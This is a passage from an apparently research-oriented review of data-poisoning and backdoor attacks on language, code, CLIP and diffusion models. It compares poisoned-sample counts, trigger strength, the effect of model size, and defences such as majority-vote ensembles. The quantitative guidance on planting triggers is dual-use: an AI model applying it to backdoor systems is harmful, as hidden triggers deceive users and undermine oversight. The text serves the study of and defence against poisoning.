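The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The squared term responds to one direction in the data, u, which can detect the trigger. If the model can't adapt u, the squared term has almost no effect in high-dimensional data, and the attack's success depends on πα². If the model learns to align u with the trigger, success depends on πα⁴.

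Cutting the poisoned fraction to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong in the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the model that learns the feature. Seddik and Seddik fix u at its ideal direction to keep the mathematics exact. When they trained u by gradient descent, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. Feature learning also lowered the trigger strength needed in neural networks trained on small image datasets, at every poisoned fraction they tried.

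They describe this as a mechanism consistent with the results for language models. However, if the trigger's strength α is fixed, πα⁴ stays the same only if the poisoning rate π does, so the attacker needs a constant fraction of poisoned examples rather than a constant number. With a fixed number of poisoned examples in a dataset 43 times as large, the trigger would have to be about 2.6 times as strong. Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen their trigger as the data grew. The theory could still fit their results if larger models represented the same phrase more distinctly, but the analysis doesn't include model size. It also assumes unlimited data, so it accounts for poisoned examples only as a fraction of the dataset.

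The theory does explain why a dose depends on the trigger as well as on the amount of poison. In Carlini and Terzis's CLIP experiments, patches larger than 16 by 16 pixels brought no significant gain, and the attack may have been weaker at 32 by 32. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives a similar limit for a family of regularized linear models. The model's alignment with the trigger, which governs the attack's success, peaks at a finite trigger strength and then declines. In Seddik and Seddik's formula for very small poisoned fractions, success instead rises with trigger strength towards a ceiling.

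*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* gives the closest theoretical support for the competition rule. It proves its limit of about D/n poisoned examples for several simple tasks, including pure memorization, where n is the number of clean examples the best learner needs. The memorization task has m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner needs on the order of m examples before it is likely to have seen any particular input. The tolerable dose is therefore about D/m, which is also the average number of times the chosen input appears in the data. The number of poisoned examples needed is thus some fixed fraction of the number of competing clean ones.

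Under the conjecture, the attacker can remove clean examples as well as add poisoned ones. The paper also cites earlier theoretical work suggesting that attacks can be defended against if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. An attack that uses a fixed number of poisoned examples would then become easier to stop as the dataset grew.

One defence the paper discusses is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote. Each poisoned example can then affect only one model. To outvote 250 corrupted models, a developer would need at least 251 clean ones that all gave the right answer, or 501 models in total. Splitting 260 billion tokens that way would leave each model with about 519 million, less than a twentieth of the data normally used to train the smallest model in the pretraining experiments.

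### The effect of model size

Larger models were easier to poison in some studies and slightly harder in another:

| Kind of model | Sizes compared | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, gibberish | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | grew with the model | about the same count needed |
| Language, command-running agents | 0.6 to 4 billion | the same for all | larger models easier to poison |
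| CLIP | 1 to 30 million | the same for all | larger models easier to poison |
| Code | 350 million and 2.7 billion | the same for both | larger model slightly harder on average |
| Diffusion | no controlled comparison found | — | unknown |

Language models of different sizes needed about the same number of poisoned examples, but model size could still have an effect that the larger training sets cancelled out. Suppose the number needed rises with the amount of training data, D, as Dᵃ and falls with the number of parameters, P, as 1/Pᵇ. When D and P grow in proportion, the experiment measures only a − b. Among the models trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the data grew about 22-fold, and the results put a − b between roughly −0.3 and 0.3, so a and b could both be close to 0 or both be 0.5.

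Suppose a developer trains a model of the same size on ten times as much text. If both exponents are 0, 250 documents are still enough, but if both are 0.5, the attacker needs about 790. Souly and colleagues cite a finding by Bowen and colleagues that larger language models are more susceptible to poisoning, so the effects of model size and dataset size could plausibly cancel. But the GPT-3.5 results from Souly and colleagues are hard to explain that way, because the model stayed the same while the dataset grew a hundredfold.

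In the code study, the difference between the two models depended on how long they had trained. The simplest attack on the larger model succeeded on 40.63% of test files after one training pass, but only 28.75% after three. The smaller model's rate after three passes was 36.88%. Aghakhani and colleagues averaged the three passes, and much of the larger model's apparent resistance comes from the later ones. A study that stopped after the first pass might have found no difference.

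Researchers can't combine these results into a single estimate of how model size affects poisoning. The CLIP models were all smaller than the smallest language or code model. The CLIP study also measured how closely patched images clustered together, the code study counted files for which at least one of ten suggestions was insecure, and the agent study allowed 32 attempts. All three studies compared success at a fixed dose. Researchers would need a dose curve for each model size to convert a difference in success into a difference in the number of poisoned examples needed. Near the top of such a curve, a large change in dose may hardly affect success.

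Diffusion models offer even less evidence about the effect of model size. Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and FLUX differ in size, but also in architecture and pretraining data. The rise in vulnerability from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4 came with longer training, not with a larger network.

### Different units and different thresholds

How much a model learns from one poisoned example depends on the kind of model. A gibberish document gives a language model hundreds of predictions to learn from, while a poisoned pair gives CLIP a single match between an image and a caption. The code files that Aghakhani and colleagues collected averaged about 9.6 kilobytes, but the insecure part of a poisoned file could be as short as one function call. Counting tokens would make documents and code files easier to compare, but it wouldn't separate the tokens that teach the attack from the rest, and it has no natural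 equivalent for images.

Even the equations in a single paper may use different units. Souly and colleagues' equation for Llama gives a success rate of 80% with about 30 poisoned examples. Their equation for Pythia is

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^b)

and reaches 80% when b is about 3.2. The paper defines b as the number of poisoned samples in both cases. But the Pythia models needed about four fully poisoned batches, so the equation makes sense only if b counts batches there. At 1,024 sequences per batch, 3.2 batches are about 3,300 sequences.

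The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the attacker's goal, even within one kind of model. In CLIP, one goal took 3 copies of a photograph and another took 300 patched images. The lethal dose conjecture concerns one test case at a time, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* objects to applying it to attacks on overall accuracy, because an attacker can't necessarily reuse the same poison against many targets.

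About 100 optimized images were enough to corrupt a diffusion model's output for one word, but Shan and colleagues had to poison 250 concepts with 100 images each, 25,000 in all, before SDXL performed worse overall than an image generator from 2017.

The studies also define success differently. In the CLIP study, an attack succeeded only if the model chose the attacker's label from 1,000 possibilities, so a random guess would succeed 0.1% of the time. In the diffusion study, any wrong subject counted, even if it wasn't the one the attacker wanted. The success rate also depends on who or what judges the images. With 500 mislabelled images, the diffusion model trained from scratch had a success rate of 77% according to the classifier and 82% according to human raters, so 500 images would be enough to reach an 80% target only if humans did the rating.

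Optimizing the poisoned examples lowers the number needed, even when the model and its clean training data stay the same. In the continued training of diffusion models, it cut the number of images needed by a factor of 7.5 to 10. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the lowest learning rate required 4.5 times as many poisoned examples as the highest. A difference of this size between two studies is therefore weak evidence that one kind of model is more vulnerable than another.

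The benefit of optimization also depends on how well the attacker knows the target model. Shan and colleagues' attack on SDXL with 200 optimized images succeeded 91% of the time when they designed the images with SDXL itself, and 72% when they used their small model trained from scratch. Wu and colleagues expected much less transfer between models. Even when two studies report the same number of optimized images, those images may differ in strength.
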